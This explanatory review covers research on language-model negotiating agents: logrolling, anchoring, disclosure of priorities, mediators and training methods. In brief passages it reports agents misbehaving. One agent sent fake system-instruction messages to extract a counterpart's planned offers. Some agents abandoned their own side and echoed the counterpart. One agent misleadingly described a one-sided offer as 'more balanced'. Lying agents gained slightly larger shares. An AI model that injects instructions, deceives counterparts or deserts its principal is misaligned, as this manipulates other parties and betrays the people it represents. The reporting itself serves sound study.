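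After the negotiation, agents named the counterpart's top priority correctly only 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers then gave the same transcripts to models that hadn't taken part, and changed only the payoff table each model was given as its own. These models were right 66.6% of the time when their own priorities matched those of the party they were judging, and 51.6% of the time when their priorities were reversed. The models were partly attributing their own priorities to the other party, the same egocentrism that De Dreu blames for the fixed-pie assumption in people.

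These models didn't reliably know the priorities, so the second view applies to them too. The first view gets little support. Li and colleagues told some pairs to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed others to mislead. The pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the available joint payoff and the pairs allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### People, language models and Bayesian agents in the same game

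In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents were programs that used a Bayesian model of the other players' values to choose the offer with the highest expected gain.

Groups of three traded coloured chips, and each group contained only one kind of player. Each player began with ten chips in each of two, three or four colours. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. On each of nine turns, one player offered some chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two could accept or refuse. The human players kept their gains from one of their two games. The game rewards the same kind of exchange as logrolling.

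| Players | Share of the maximum total gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

People and GPT-4o earned similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips, and some said afterwards that they wanted to be fair. The language models made cautious, conciliatory offers, sometimes giving up to five chips for each one they requested, and other models usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and were often refused.

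A group's total can hide how much one player gives away. Suppose a player who values blue chips at $0.20 gives five of them to a player who values them at $0.90, for one green chip worth $0.50 to both. The first player loses $0.50 and the second gains $4.00, so the group gains $3.50 from a trade that the first player should have refused. A model that makes such offers could do much worse than people against a tougher counterpart, even though its groups score about the same as groups of people.

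The players couldn't send messages, so polite conversation doesn't explain the models' generosity. But nobody told the models what the other players valued, so the study can't show whether they would have used that knowledge. The Bayesian agents' lead may also exaggerate their skill, because they assumed that others would accept any profitable trade and played only against programs that did. The two language models date from 2024.

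### Training to be agreeable

Companies train chatbots to be helpful, partly by rewarding answers that people like. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that this teaches models to agree with whoever they are talking to, and therefore concede too early. Hua, Huang and colleagues also blame this training in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), and report that leading models routinely abandoned contested positions after limited resistance. Qian and colleagues suggest that models may have learned from cooperative conversations to avoid friction, and may also be biased against unequal results. By contrast, *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training that rewards economic gain produces bolder opening offers and firmer replies.

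A model can accommodate its counterpart so much that it stops representing its own side. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied more than 2,500 conversations, including car sales and hotel bookings, and found that agents sometimes dropped their role and began to talk like their counterpart. The rate ranged from 5% to 70% depending on the model and setting. Among reasoning models, it was about 33% at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

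General agreeableness doesn't explain the car negotiations very well, though. Qwen3 sellers tended to make offers that suited what they believed the buyer wanted, but Qwen3 buyers tended to do the opposite. If training had simply made the model agreeable, it should have accommodated the other side in both roles, as DeepSeek-R1 did. Perhaps the seller's role resembles a chatbot's usual job of serving a customer, so the habit of accommodating is strongest there.

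### Anchoring on the first price

Models may instead stay close to the first number they see. In 123 sales of sedans, Cosentino and colleagues found that the final price was strongly predicted by the first price proposed, and only weakly by the weight each side put on price. If the agents had traded on their priorities, buyers who cared most about price would have paid less and given up more on other terms.

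First and final prices can be correlated without anchoring, because an opening offer can also carry information. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models negotiate supply contracts in which only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. When the buyer opened, the correlation between the first and final quantities was 0.91 overall, but 0.35 among high-demand buyers and 0.31 among low-demand buyers. Most of the overall correlation arose because buyers with high demand asked for more at the start and ended up with more.

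An experiment that changed the opening offer gives stronger evidence. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) told some sellers to open above their target price. On a scale where 1 means the buyer paid its target price, GPT-4o buyers scored −0.04 normally and −0.41 against these sellers. Warning the buyer about the tactic raised the score only to −0.35. The effect was weaker for QwQ, a reasoning model, and disappeared when QwQ received the warning. The researchers also assigned the buyers different personalities and found no link between agreeableness and anchoring, which suggests anchoring isn't just a form of politeness.

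Anchoring affects people too. In *Startup Contracting and Entrepreneur-Investor Bargaining (Long Version)* (2026), first offers also predicted final shares among the human participants. Anchoring doesn't always prevent logrolling, and in Moran and Ritov's study it helped logrolling offers raise joint profit. It can explain why a bad starting point persists, but not why an agent that knows the priorities doesn't open with a good package.

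### Weak planning over several turns

A negotiator may need several turns to complete a trade, holding firm on one term while waiting for movement on another. Cosentino and colleagues think the models lack this kind of planning, and the failure of their template supports that view. Qian and colleagues found a similar problem in the chip game, where GPT-4o often traded chips away early and then couldn't take a better offer later. In Hua and colleagues' negotiations, the ability to predict the counterpart's next move was related to better results, but the ability to infer preferences was not. That would make sense if the difficulty is in planning, which requires anticipating how the counterpart will respond.

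But models can fail to use what they know even when they don't need a long plan. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) calls this the *knowing-doing gap*. In one of its experiments, a model had to calculate which of several options to try next in a simple game of chance. The model's reasoning was correct 89% of the time, but it often failed to act on that reasoning.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found the same gap in games where a model repeatedly chose between two actions against an opponent with a fixed strategy. They estimated the model's belief about that strategy from its internal activity. Choosing the best action for that belief would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. Writing the belief into the prompt didn't consistently help, much as the list of priorities didn't reliably help the car sellers. Models that hadn't been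 trained as assistants behaved similarly, which is further evidence that agreeableness isn't the whole explanation.

In these games the best action follows directly from the belief, with no need to plan ahead. However, the models had to reply with a single letter, while the car negotiators could write out their reasoning, so the car sellers may have failed for a different reason. They may have been unable to coordinate concessions over many turns, or to turn the list of priorities into even one good offer. The template experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the agents chose the trades themselves and had to pursue them against a counterpart with plans of its own.

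## Does telling negotiators each other's priorities solve the problem?

The four explanations for missed trades imply different effects when both sides learn each other's priorities from a source they trust. If negotiators keep quiet because honesty is risky, disclosure should help a lot, since nobody has to decide whether to be honest. If they wrongly assume that their interests are opposed, it should also help, and a priority ranking should be enough to correct them. If good trades are hard to search for, disclosure should help more when there are more issues, and exact points should help more than a ranking. If language models can't act on what they know, disclosure should do little for them. In the car negotiations, disclosure brought deals closer to the Pareto frontier, but most of the benefit went to the buyers.

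The amount of detail negotiators get about each other's priorities matters because the same information can help them both create and claim value. If the employer in the salary example learns only that the candidate cares most about remote days, it can see that offering remote days in return for a low salary is worth trying, but it can't tell how few days the candidate would accept. An employer that also sees the candidate's points can calculate that three days would still be slightly better for the candidate than the compromise. It can then hold back the fourth day, which raises its own payoff but lowers the joint payoff.

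### A trading game with three levels of disclosure

Erdogan and colleagues tested how much detail helps, using ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Two copies of the same model, called A and B, bargained over an exchange of goods. Each good works like an issue, and the options are the numbers of units that can change hands.

Payoffs are additive, with every unit of a good worth a fixed number of points to each agent. Let v be an agent's list of points per unit, t_A the list of quantities A gives, and t_B the list of quantities B gives. The gains from a deal are then

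g_A = v_A · (t_B − t_A) and g_B = v_B · (t_A − t_B),

where the dot means multiplying good by good and adding up the results. Without a deal, both gains are zero.

Both agents could always see who owned what. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knew only its own points. At the middle level, it also saw how the counterpart ranked the goods, and at the highest level it saw the counterpart's exact points. The researchers put this information in the prompts, so the agents didn't have to trust each other to get it. The agents could still say whatever they liked to each other.

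The main experiment used 90 markets with two goods, X and Y. Each agent owned between two and six units of one good and one unit of the other, and preferred the good that the counterpart had more of. The agents could exchange up to eight messages and make up to three proposals each. Their instructions were to get the most for themselves, and not to accept an offer merely because it was better than nothing.

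In one such market, A owns three units of X and one of Y, and B owns one of X and three of Y. A values X at 5 points and Y at 95, while B values X at 55 and Y at 45.

| Deal | A's gain | B's gain | Total | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three X for three Y | 270 | 30 | 300 | 100% |
| Three X for two Y | 175 | 75 | 250 | 83% |
| Three X for one Y | 80 | 120 | 200 | 67% |
| Two X for two Y | 180 | 20 | 200 | 67% |

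The full swap gives the highest total, but B gets only a tenth of it. B can more than double its gain by keeping one unit of Y, and A still does far better than with no deal.

Erdogan and colleagues measured three things:

- *Realized performance* is the total gain from the final deal, as a share of the highest total possible in that market. It is zero if the agents fail to agree.
- *Candidate quality* is the same share for the best proposal that either agent made, counting only proposals that would leave neither agent worse off than no deal.
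- The *realization gap* is candidate quality minus realized performance.

Suppose A proposes the full swap, B answers with three X for two Y, and A accepts. Candidate quality is 100% because A proposed the best possible deal, but realized performance is 83% because the agents agreed on a worse one. The gap is 17 percentage points.

The researchers call B's reply an *extractive counteroffer*, meaning one that gives the agent making it more than the previous offer did but reduces both the counterpart's gain and the total. Here B gains 45 points and A loses 95.

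### Rankings against exact values

With two goods, exact values helped some models and hurt others. These are four of the results for realized performance:

| Model | With rankings | With exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

The models whose total gains fell tended to make more extractive counteroffers when they could see exact values. In the 30 markets where B had more room to claim, as in the example, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both averaged 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation when they saw rankings. With exact values, GPT-6 Sol averaged 1.50 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.13. But extractive counteroffers don't always lower the total. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them with exact values, yet its total gains rose. Claude Sonnet 5 made them at both levels of disclosure,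 but with exact values its best proposals improved enough for both agents to end up with more.

The pattern also appeared when different models bargained with each other. Exact values raised the total for Claude Sonnet 5 paired with Grok 4.3 by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the type of market. For GPT-5.1 paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash, they lowered it by about 10 points in markets where one agent had more room to claim than the other. The study's two other games were haggling over a single price and an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Exact values had mixed effects there too, though in the auction they lowered total gains for nine of the ten models.

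A ranking did so well with two goods partly because it was enough to identify the best deal. If A prefers Y and B prefers X, both agents gain from every one-for-one swap, so they should keep swapping until one agent runs out of the good it is giving away. Knowing the exact values would only help an agent work out how far it could depart from that deal before the counterpart would be better off refusing.

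The lower totals don't necessarily mean that the agents missed trades. In the example, three X for one Y and two X for two Y both total 200 points. Two for two is inefficient because both agents would prefer the full swap. But three X for one Y is on the Pareto frontier, since no other deal would give A more without giving B less. B has claimed more, which lowers the total in this game because B values the Y it keeps less than A does.

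GPT-6 Sol's results look more like harder claiming than failed logrolling. In the markets where B had more room to claim, disclosing exact values raised B's gain by 11.1% of the maximum total and lowered A's by 22.5%. A therefore lost about two points for each point B gained, roughly the same ratio as in the example when B keeps back one unit of Y.

Claiming a larger share reduced the total gain in this game because the agents had no money to divide. Suppose A could also pay B cash worth 60 points to each of them. The full swap would then give A 210 points and B 90, which is better for both than trading three X for two Y. Most real negotiations include a price or something like it, so B could ask for a larger share without reducing the total gain. The game may therefore exaggerate how much harm exact information does.

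Exact information also makes it easier to challenge a misleading claim. In one negotiation, a GPT-5.1 agent described its counteroffer as "more balanced" even though it raised that agent's share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The counterpart, which could see both sides' values, objected, and they settled on a deal that divided the gains more evenly.

### More goods and longer conversations

Rankings lost their advantage when there were more goods to trade. With ten goods, exact values improved the best proposals of all ten models and raised the total gains of nine, while GPT-6 Sol's total gains hardly changed. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with exact values when there were two goods, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum.

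The reason is that a ranking no longer identifies the best deal. With ten goods, if each agent handed over everything it had plenty of, the total would be only 43–72% of the maximum, because some goods were already with the agent who valued them more. The agents therefore had to choose which goods to include in the trade. Suppose A ranks a good third and B ranks it fourth. It could be worth 60 points to A and 40 to B, or 40 to A and 60 to B, so the rankings don't show who should have it, but anyone who can see the exact values can simply compare them.

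This fits the third view, which predicts that information becomes more valuable as the search gets harder. But the evidence comes from 12 markets at each size, made from six originals by swapping the names of the goods. Adding goods also changed which trades were available, so difficulty wasn't the only thing that varied. And every model ran at low reasoning effort, which probably made the search harder than necessary.

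Longer conversations partly made up for the lack of disclosure. In six markets with two goods, Erdogan and colleagues raised the message limit from two to twelve. For eight of the ten models, this helped more when the agents knew only their own values than when they could see everything. GPT-5.1 gained 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values and 2.8 when they could see everything.

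With only two messages, A can make only one offer, and B can only accept it or let the negotiation end. If A doesn't know what B values, it has to guess. With twelve messages, the agents can ask questions, make several offers and learn from the replies. Evidently self-interested models can still exchange enough information to trade, at least when there are only two goods, though some of the improvement may come from trying more offers.

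### Giving the information to a mediator

If knowing exact values helps negotiators find good deals but also claim more, it may be better to give the values to someone with no share to claim. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four models in the 30 two-good markets where B had more room to claim. A third copy of the model acted as mediator and was told to maximize the total gain. It proposed one trade, which A and B each accepted or refused in private.

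When the mediator had exact values, it came close to the maximum total. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, all four models did worse with exact values than with rankings. But direct negotiation worked better than mediation when the mediator had only the rankings or no information about values. The agents could learn from each other's replies, while the mediator had only one chance to get the proposal right.

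The two procedures also differed in ways other than who had the information. The mediator had a different goal, and its proposal was final, so neither agent could reply with an extractive counteroffer. In the example, a mediator that maximizes the total would propose the full swap, which gives A 270 points and B 30. B would accept, because refusing would leave it with nothing. But B might get 75 or even 120 points by bargaining directly, so it has good reason not to want a mediator.

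The researchers also gave the mediator the true values. A mediator who has to ask for them faces the same dilemma of honesty as the negotiators. Suppose B falsely tells the mediator that a unit of Y is worth 60 points to it instead of 45. The full swap then seems to leave B 15 points worse off, so the mediator expects B to refuse and proposes three X for two Y instead. The lie raises B's gain from 30 points to 75. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof describes this problem, in which a go-between can't get honest answers unless the negotiators benefit from giving them.

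### Improving a deal after both sides have agreed

In 1985, Howard Raiffa of Harvard Business School suggested a way to make honesty less risky, which he called *post-settlement settlement*. The parties first negotiate a deal, then look for a better one. The first deal stands unless both accept the replacement. Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simple version in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the agreement. In another version, a neutral third party talks to each side separately and proposes the new deal.

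The first deal becomes each side's walk-away value in the second stage. If the employer and the candidate have agreed on the compromise, neither can end up with fewer than 70 points, however much they reveal. Four packages are better for both of them:

| Salary level | Remote days | Employer | Candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 85 | 85 |
| 0 | 3 | 110 | 75 |
| 1 | 4 | 75 | 110 |

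Both negotiators still have some reason to lie, because the employer prefers the third package and the candidate prefers the fourth. But an honest negotiator now risks only getting a smaller share of the improvement. Before they had a deal, an honest employer could have ended up with 50 points.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) adds that some information is worth hiding only until the parties agree on a price. A buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch will hide the deadline during price negotiations, because the seller could use it to ask for more. Once the price is settled, the buyer can safely mention the deadline and may learn that the seller also wants to finish quickly. The paper cites an experiment by Sander Onderstal and Yang Yang in which suppliers competing for a contract knew which project location the buyer valued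 most. When asked before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended that location, but 94% of winners did afterwards. The location was also the cheapest for suppliers, and mentioning it early could have led them to bid lower prices.

The argument is weaker for logrolling, which may require changing terms the parties have just settled. An employer who agreed to salary level 2 and now wants level 0 has to reopen the salary, which makes the candidate's priorities useful for bargaining again.

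Earlier attempts at post-settlement settlement had mixed results, as Yang and Nyarko describe. In 1997, Arvind Rangaswamy and Richard Shell reported on software that asked each side to put numbers on its preferences, then suggested packages that both should like better than their deal. Of the 14 pairs with inefficient deals that reached this stage, six reopened the deal and three improved it. In 2016, Johannes Gettinger and colleagues studied 163 pairs with inefficient deals on Inspire, an online negotiation system. Only 52 entered the second stage, and 21 improved their deal, about one in eight of the 163.

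One likely reason is that preferences changed during the negotiation. Rangaswamy and Shell's participants said theirs had, so packages calculated from their earlier answers no longer appealed to them. Inspire didn't let people revise their preferences at this stage. Another likely reason is that people had to start negotiating with their counterpart again to get the improvement, which some found unpleasant.

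### A confidential intermediary

Yang and Nyarko designed their experiment to avoid these difficulties. They recruited 344 people in the United States to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web address. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Participants received $3 and could earn up to $3 more, depending on how good the final agreement was for them. They weren't competing with their counterpart for the bonus.

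In half of the experiment, the first agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and seller separately for three minutes each after they had agreed. It could read their negotiation and the deal but not their confidential instructions, though they could paste in anything they wanted to share. The system then used both interviews to write a new proposal, which took effect only if both accepted it, so they didn't have to negotiate again.

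Of the 75 pairs who reached this stage, 65 (87%) accepted the proposal. In nine pairs only one person accepted, and in one pair both refused. People who had the intermediary rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 for those who didn't. They also thought the agreement was fairer.

The improvements came mainly from added terms. The intermediary left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 proposals. Only 16% of the original deals in this group contained any terms besides price, but every proposal did. Seventy proposals specified the timing or method of payment, and 65 dealt with the transfer of the web address or its fees.

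This goes beyond logrolling over a fixed list of issues. If the intermediary had been trading concessions on other terms against the price, the price should have moved more often. Much of what it did was closer to the last of Pruitt's five methods, devising new options that serve the interests behind each side's demands. That can require knowing more than how each side ranks the issues. For example, publicity for the seller came up in 109 of the 152 interviews, but only 28% of the participants with a codable answer wanted it, so an intermediary that assumed everyone did would often have been wrong.

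The experiment also measured acceptance and satisfaction instead of payoffs. Both sides' acceptance suggests that neither expected to be worse off, but it doesn't show how much they gained or how close the new deals were to the Pareto frontier. Someone may accept a sentence about who pays the transfer fee because it does no harm. The higher satisfaction could also come partly from an interviewer's attention, since the other pairs had no comparable conversation. Or it could come partly from reading in the instructions that the system would look for "win-win improvements".

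Even so, far more pairs improved their deal, at least in their own judgment, than in the earlier experiments. A short interview and a yes-or-no decision require much less of people than another round of bargaining. The original deals were also so sparse that the new proposals had a lot of room to improve on them.

### Which explanations gain and which lose

These results favour the third view most, because exact information became more useful when there were more goods and therefore more possible deals. They also give the first view some support. Agents used exact values to claim more, so a negotiator has good reason to keep their own values private. But sharing only a ranking avoids much of this risk, and with two goods a ranking was enough for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 to reach about 97% of the maximum.

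The second view can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna still missed about 30% of the possible gain when they had this information. An agent that prefers Y and reads in its prompt that the counterpart prefers X has no reason to assume their interests are opposed. It's still unclear whether telling people each other's priorities solves the problem. Human negotiators weren't told these priorities before they bargained in either the trading game or the web-address experiment, so the best evidence is still the feedback experiment, in which people who learned their opponents' interests reached better agreements in later tasks.

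The fourth view fits Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna better, because the ranking was enough for them to work out that they should swap everything. But it doesn't hold for language models in general. GPT-6 Sol used rankings to reach nearly the best possible total and exact values to claim more, a skill the car sellers seemed to lack.

### When an agent doesn't know what its own side wants

All four explanations assume that negotiators know their own payoffs. In most experiments they do, because the researchers give them a payoff table. But an agent that bargains for someone else, its *principal*, has to find out what that person wants, and it may get this wrong even if it negotiates perfectly.

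Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested agents in this position. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted for five minutes about their reading tastes with Claude, the company's language model. For each employee, an agent running on Claude then bargained with other people's agents for a book the employee would enjoy. The participants also ranked ten books so the researchers could compare each person's ranking with the agent's.

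The agents agreed with their principals on 61% of pairs of books (about 27 of 45), compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It concluded that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

Disclosure can't solve this problem, because an agent can only disclose what it believes. Suppose the candidate's agent wrongly thinks the candidate cares most about salary, and the employer's agent wrongly thinks the employer cares most about limiting remote days. Each honestly tells the other, and they agree on the top salary with no remote days. This is the bad trade, which gives the employer and candidate 40 points each, although the agents calculate that both sides get 100.

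Suppose each agent has a 61% chance of knowing which issue its principal puts first, and the agents otherwise negotiate perfectly. They make the good trade when both are right (37% of the time) and the bad trade when both are wrong (15%). When only one is wrong (48%), both sides seem to have the same priorities, so they compromise. Each principal then gets about 77 points on average, only 7 more than from always compromising, while always making the good trade would bring 30 more. Ranking books isn't the same task as ranking issues, but the example shows how much of the gain from logrolling can be lost when agents misjudge their own side's priorities.

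Requiring both sides to accept the deal doesn't prevent the bad trade if the agents make that decision, because each agent would approve it. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the participants made the final decision themselves, so they could refuse a proposal based on a misunderstanding of what they wanted.

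## Do stronger models, better prompts or training solve it?

GPT-6 Sol did much better than some weaker models in the trading game when given only rankings, so missed trades might become rarer as models improve. Developers can also write better instructions or train a model on the results of its own negotiations.

### From no deal to poor deals

Early models often failed to reach any deal. Davidson and colleagues had each model bargain with a copy of itself over one or two issues for at most ten rounds. Before every message, each side wrote a private note of the terms it would accept, and the researchers counted an agreement if the two sides' notes matched. GPT-4 agreed in 28% of its games, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude 2 in 61%. Some models couldn't complete a game with more than two issues. The models had the most trouble with cooperative games.

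By 2026, models could reach agreement easily. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on AgenticPay, a set of 160 tasks such as renting an apartment or ordering food. Each contract set a price and other terms, such as the length of a lease or the right to return a product. Only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations ran out of time, depending on the model, and most were short. But the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the maximum joint gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within five percentage points of the maximum most often, but only 21.2% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 14.5% of the time.

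Payoffs in these tasks are additive and in money, so the price moves value from one side to the other without changing the total. Only the other terms can raise the total. Suppose each extra month on a lease costs the tenant $30 in lost flexibility and is worth $50 to the landlord. Every added month creates $20, so the best lease is the longest one allowed, with a lower rent to compensate the tenant. If each extra month cost the tenant $60 instead, the best lease would be the shortest one allowed. A medium-length lease is inefficient in both cases, so agents that meet halfway on every term will lose value on most of them.

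The 21.2% figure probably understates how well these models can logroll, though. The researchers told the agents to keep their preferences confidential, which rules out the simplest way to find a trade. Many tasks also had several buyers or sellers, and the researchers calculated the maximum for those from the best possible pairing. Two agents could therefore agree on ideal terms and still fall short because one of them should have dealt with someone else. Scores were low both in these markets (30.7 out of 100) and in one-to-one negotiations (36.4), on a scale that also rewards speed and an equal split.

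### Compared with business students

*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results on cases adapted from MBA negotiation courses. In one case, 23 pairs of students negotiated a job offer with several terms, as did 13 models, each paired with copies of itself. The score was how much the two sides together gained over their walk-away values, as a share of the largest possible gain. In the salary example, if each side could get 50 points elsewhere, the compromise would score 40% and the good trade 100%.

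They also tested each model with two additional steps before its replies. In one, the model kept track of the negotiation and inferred what the counterpart wanted. In the other, it set goals and tactics for the round. These are some of the average scores:

| Negotiators | Without the extra steps | With the extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
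| Grok-3 | 85.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

Without the extra steps, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 created significantly more value than the students, while several models, including the last three in the table, created significantly less. With the steps, no model did significantly worse than the students. This is good evidence that some language models can trade across issues and that others can with help.

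The comparison somewhat favors the models. Before testing a model, the researchers checked that it could reach a valid agreement in this same job case, and they left out those that couldn't. Nobody screened the students this way. A model bargaining with a copy of itself also faces a counterpart with the same habits. Two obliging negotiators may trade well because neither takes advantage of the other, but the same model might do badly against a tougher counterpart.

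Better arithmetic may not explain how well the stronger models trade, because a model that calculates poorly can also find good trades. In games between different models, GPT-5 calculated correctly 99.6% of the time, Grok-3 15.3% and GPT-4.1 5.4%. Yet Grok-3's pairs captured 96.2% of the possible gain in the job case when they had the extra steps. This makes sense if a negotiator can find a good trade by conceding on whatever matters least to it, as Kelley's rule suggests, without adding up the points for each package.

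Creating value and claiming it turned out to be different skills. When GPT-5 haggled with students over the price of a property, it took 60.3% of the gain. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8%, even though GPT-5 had the extra steps. The students' small lead could be due to chance, and they had just had a lesson on trading across issues. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 created less value than the students did, but the model was among the leaders in Zhu and colleagues' ranking of models that played multi-issue games against each other. That ranking was based on the share each side took.

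As the first view predicts, models that lied more than their counterparts took larger shares, but only slightly. The researchers estimate that a model that always lied would take about three percentage points more from an honest counterpart than another honest model would.

### What a prompt can change

The extra steps in PieArena are a form of prompting, and they helped weaker models much more than GPT-5. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) studied a much wider range of prompts through a competition. People from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then negotiated with each other in over 180,000 negotiations. The final round covered the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two contracts left room for logrolling.

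GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and firmness). Across all negotiations, agents with warmer prompts earned more points and created more value because they reached more deals. Among completed deals in the multi-issue scenarios, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and warmth had no significant effect on the value created.

For example, suppose a warm agent and a cold agent both settle for the compromise whenever they reach a deal in the salary negotiation. The warm agent reaches a deal nine times in ten and the cold one seven times in ten. If failures count as zero, the average joint payoff is 126 points for the warm agent and 98 for the cold one. Failing less often is useful, but it accounts for the whole difference, since neither agent ever trades across issues.

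Dominance mainly helped agents claim value. Dominant agents got better prices for the chair and, among completed deals, earned more points in the multi-issue scenarios, but they reached fewer deals. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes one agent, told by its designer to win by "ruthless tactics", that drove away so many counterparts that it struggled to claim value at all. Another agent acted as a therapist, listening carefully and then using what it learned to get as much as possible. It did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it.

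The therapist's mix of concern and firmness seems to fit dual concern theory. If the theory held for these agents in general, warmth should have helped dominant agents more than submissive ones, but Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction of this kind for any outcome. However, people chose how warm or dominant to make their agents, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully people wrote them.

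The agent with the most points in the multi-issue scenarios had instructions to prepare step by step. Before negotiating, it had to:

- work out its role and goals;
- decide how much each item mattered and why;
- set acceptable prices and a point at which it would walk away;
- consider what the counterpart might want;
- compare possible strategies.

It also had to hide this reasoning from the counterpart. The agent ranked in the 99th percentile for value created, and its counterparts gave the experience of dealing with it the second-highest rating of any agent. This suggests that careful preparation can improve both creating and claiming value, but the evidence comes from a single prompt that gave many instructions at once. Models that already write out their reasoning, such as Qwen3 in the car negotiations, may also gain less from such a prompt.

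What a prompt asks the model to think about probably matters as well. AgenticPay's agents wrote a private assessment of the counterpart before each message, covering its lowest or highest acceptable price, its tactics and a plan. When Liu and colleagues removed this step from an open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, its score in one-to-one negotiations fell from 30.9 to 27.4. The step helped, but it directed attention to the price, and changing the price can't raise the total in these tasks. The extra steps in PieArena included inferring the counterpart's preferences, which is the information needed for a trade. Even directing agents toward trades isn't always enough, since forcing them to pair every concession with a demand didn't bring the car negotiators closer to the frontier.

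One competitor's agent sent messages that looked like system instructions, asking the counterpart to list its planned offers from first to last and promising that they would stay hidden. This worked well for claiming value, but counterparts rated the agent near the bottom for satisfaction. Disclosure is riskier for an agent that can be tricked into revealing the worst offer it would accept.

In the book market described earlier, Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the results of the negotiations more than the instructions did.

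### How a final payoff trains a whole conversation

Unlike prompting, *reinforcement learning* changes the model itself, by making behaviour that earned a high reward more likely to recur. In a negotiation, the reward usually comes only at the end, when researchers can score the deal, so they have to decide how much credit each message deserves.

The simplest approach gives all of the agent's messages in a negotiation the same credit and ignores the counterpart's. A program runs several negotiations from the same starting point and compares their rewards. If one earned 0.7 and the others averaged 0.5, training makes everything the agent wrote in that one slightly more likely. Over many negotiations, useful messages should appear more often in successful negotiations than in poor ones, but a single success also reinforces any mistakes the agent made in it.

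Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, use a more precise method. They train a second model to predict the final reward from the conversation so far and the agent's next message. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. The agent completes 400 negotiations, and the researchers record them.
2. They label each of the agent's messages with the eventual reward, reduced by 10% for every further turn the agent needed. If the agent's last message is number τ and the reward is r, message t gets the label 0.9^(τ−t) × r.
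3. The second model learns to predict these labels.
4. The agent writes several possible replies at various points in the recorded conversations. The second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Suppose an agent reaches a deal with its fourth message and earns a reward of 1.6. The labels for its four messages are 1.17, 1.30, 1.44 and 1.60. Using the first message to ask about the counterpart's priorities earns nothing immediately, but if such questions tend to lead to better deals, the second model will learn to score them higher. The agent can then learn to ask them without playing out the rest of the conversation each time.

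### A trade learned from points alone

One of the six games in the study is Deal or No Deal, in which two agents divide books, hats and balls that they value differently. Suppose there are three books, one hat and two balls, with these private values:

| Item | Points each to the agent | Points each to the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Book (3) | 2 | 0 |
| Hat (1) | 2 | 2 |
| Ball (2) | 1 | 4 |

The whole collection is worth 10 points to each side. The best joint payoff is 16, which requires the agent to take all the books and the counterpart to take both balls. The hat can go to either of them. Here are four possible deals:

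| The agent takes | Agent | Counterpart | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two books, one ball | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Three books | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Two books, one ball, the hat | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Three books, the hat | 8 | 8 | 16 |

An agent that starts from the first deal can logroll by trading its ball for the last book, which raises its own payoff by one point and the counterpart's by four. It can also simply take the hat, which raises its own payoff by two points and lowers the counterpart's by two. The fourth deal combines both moves.

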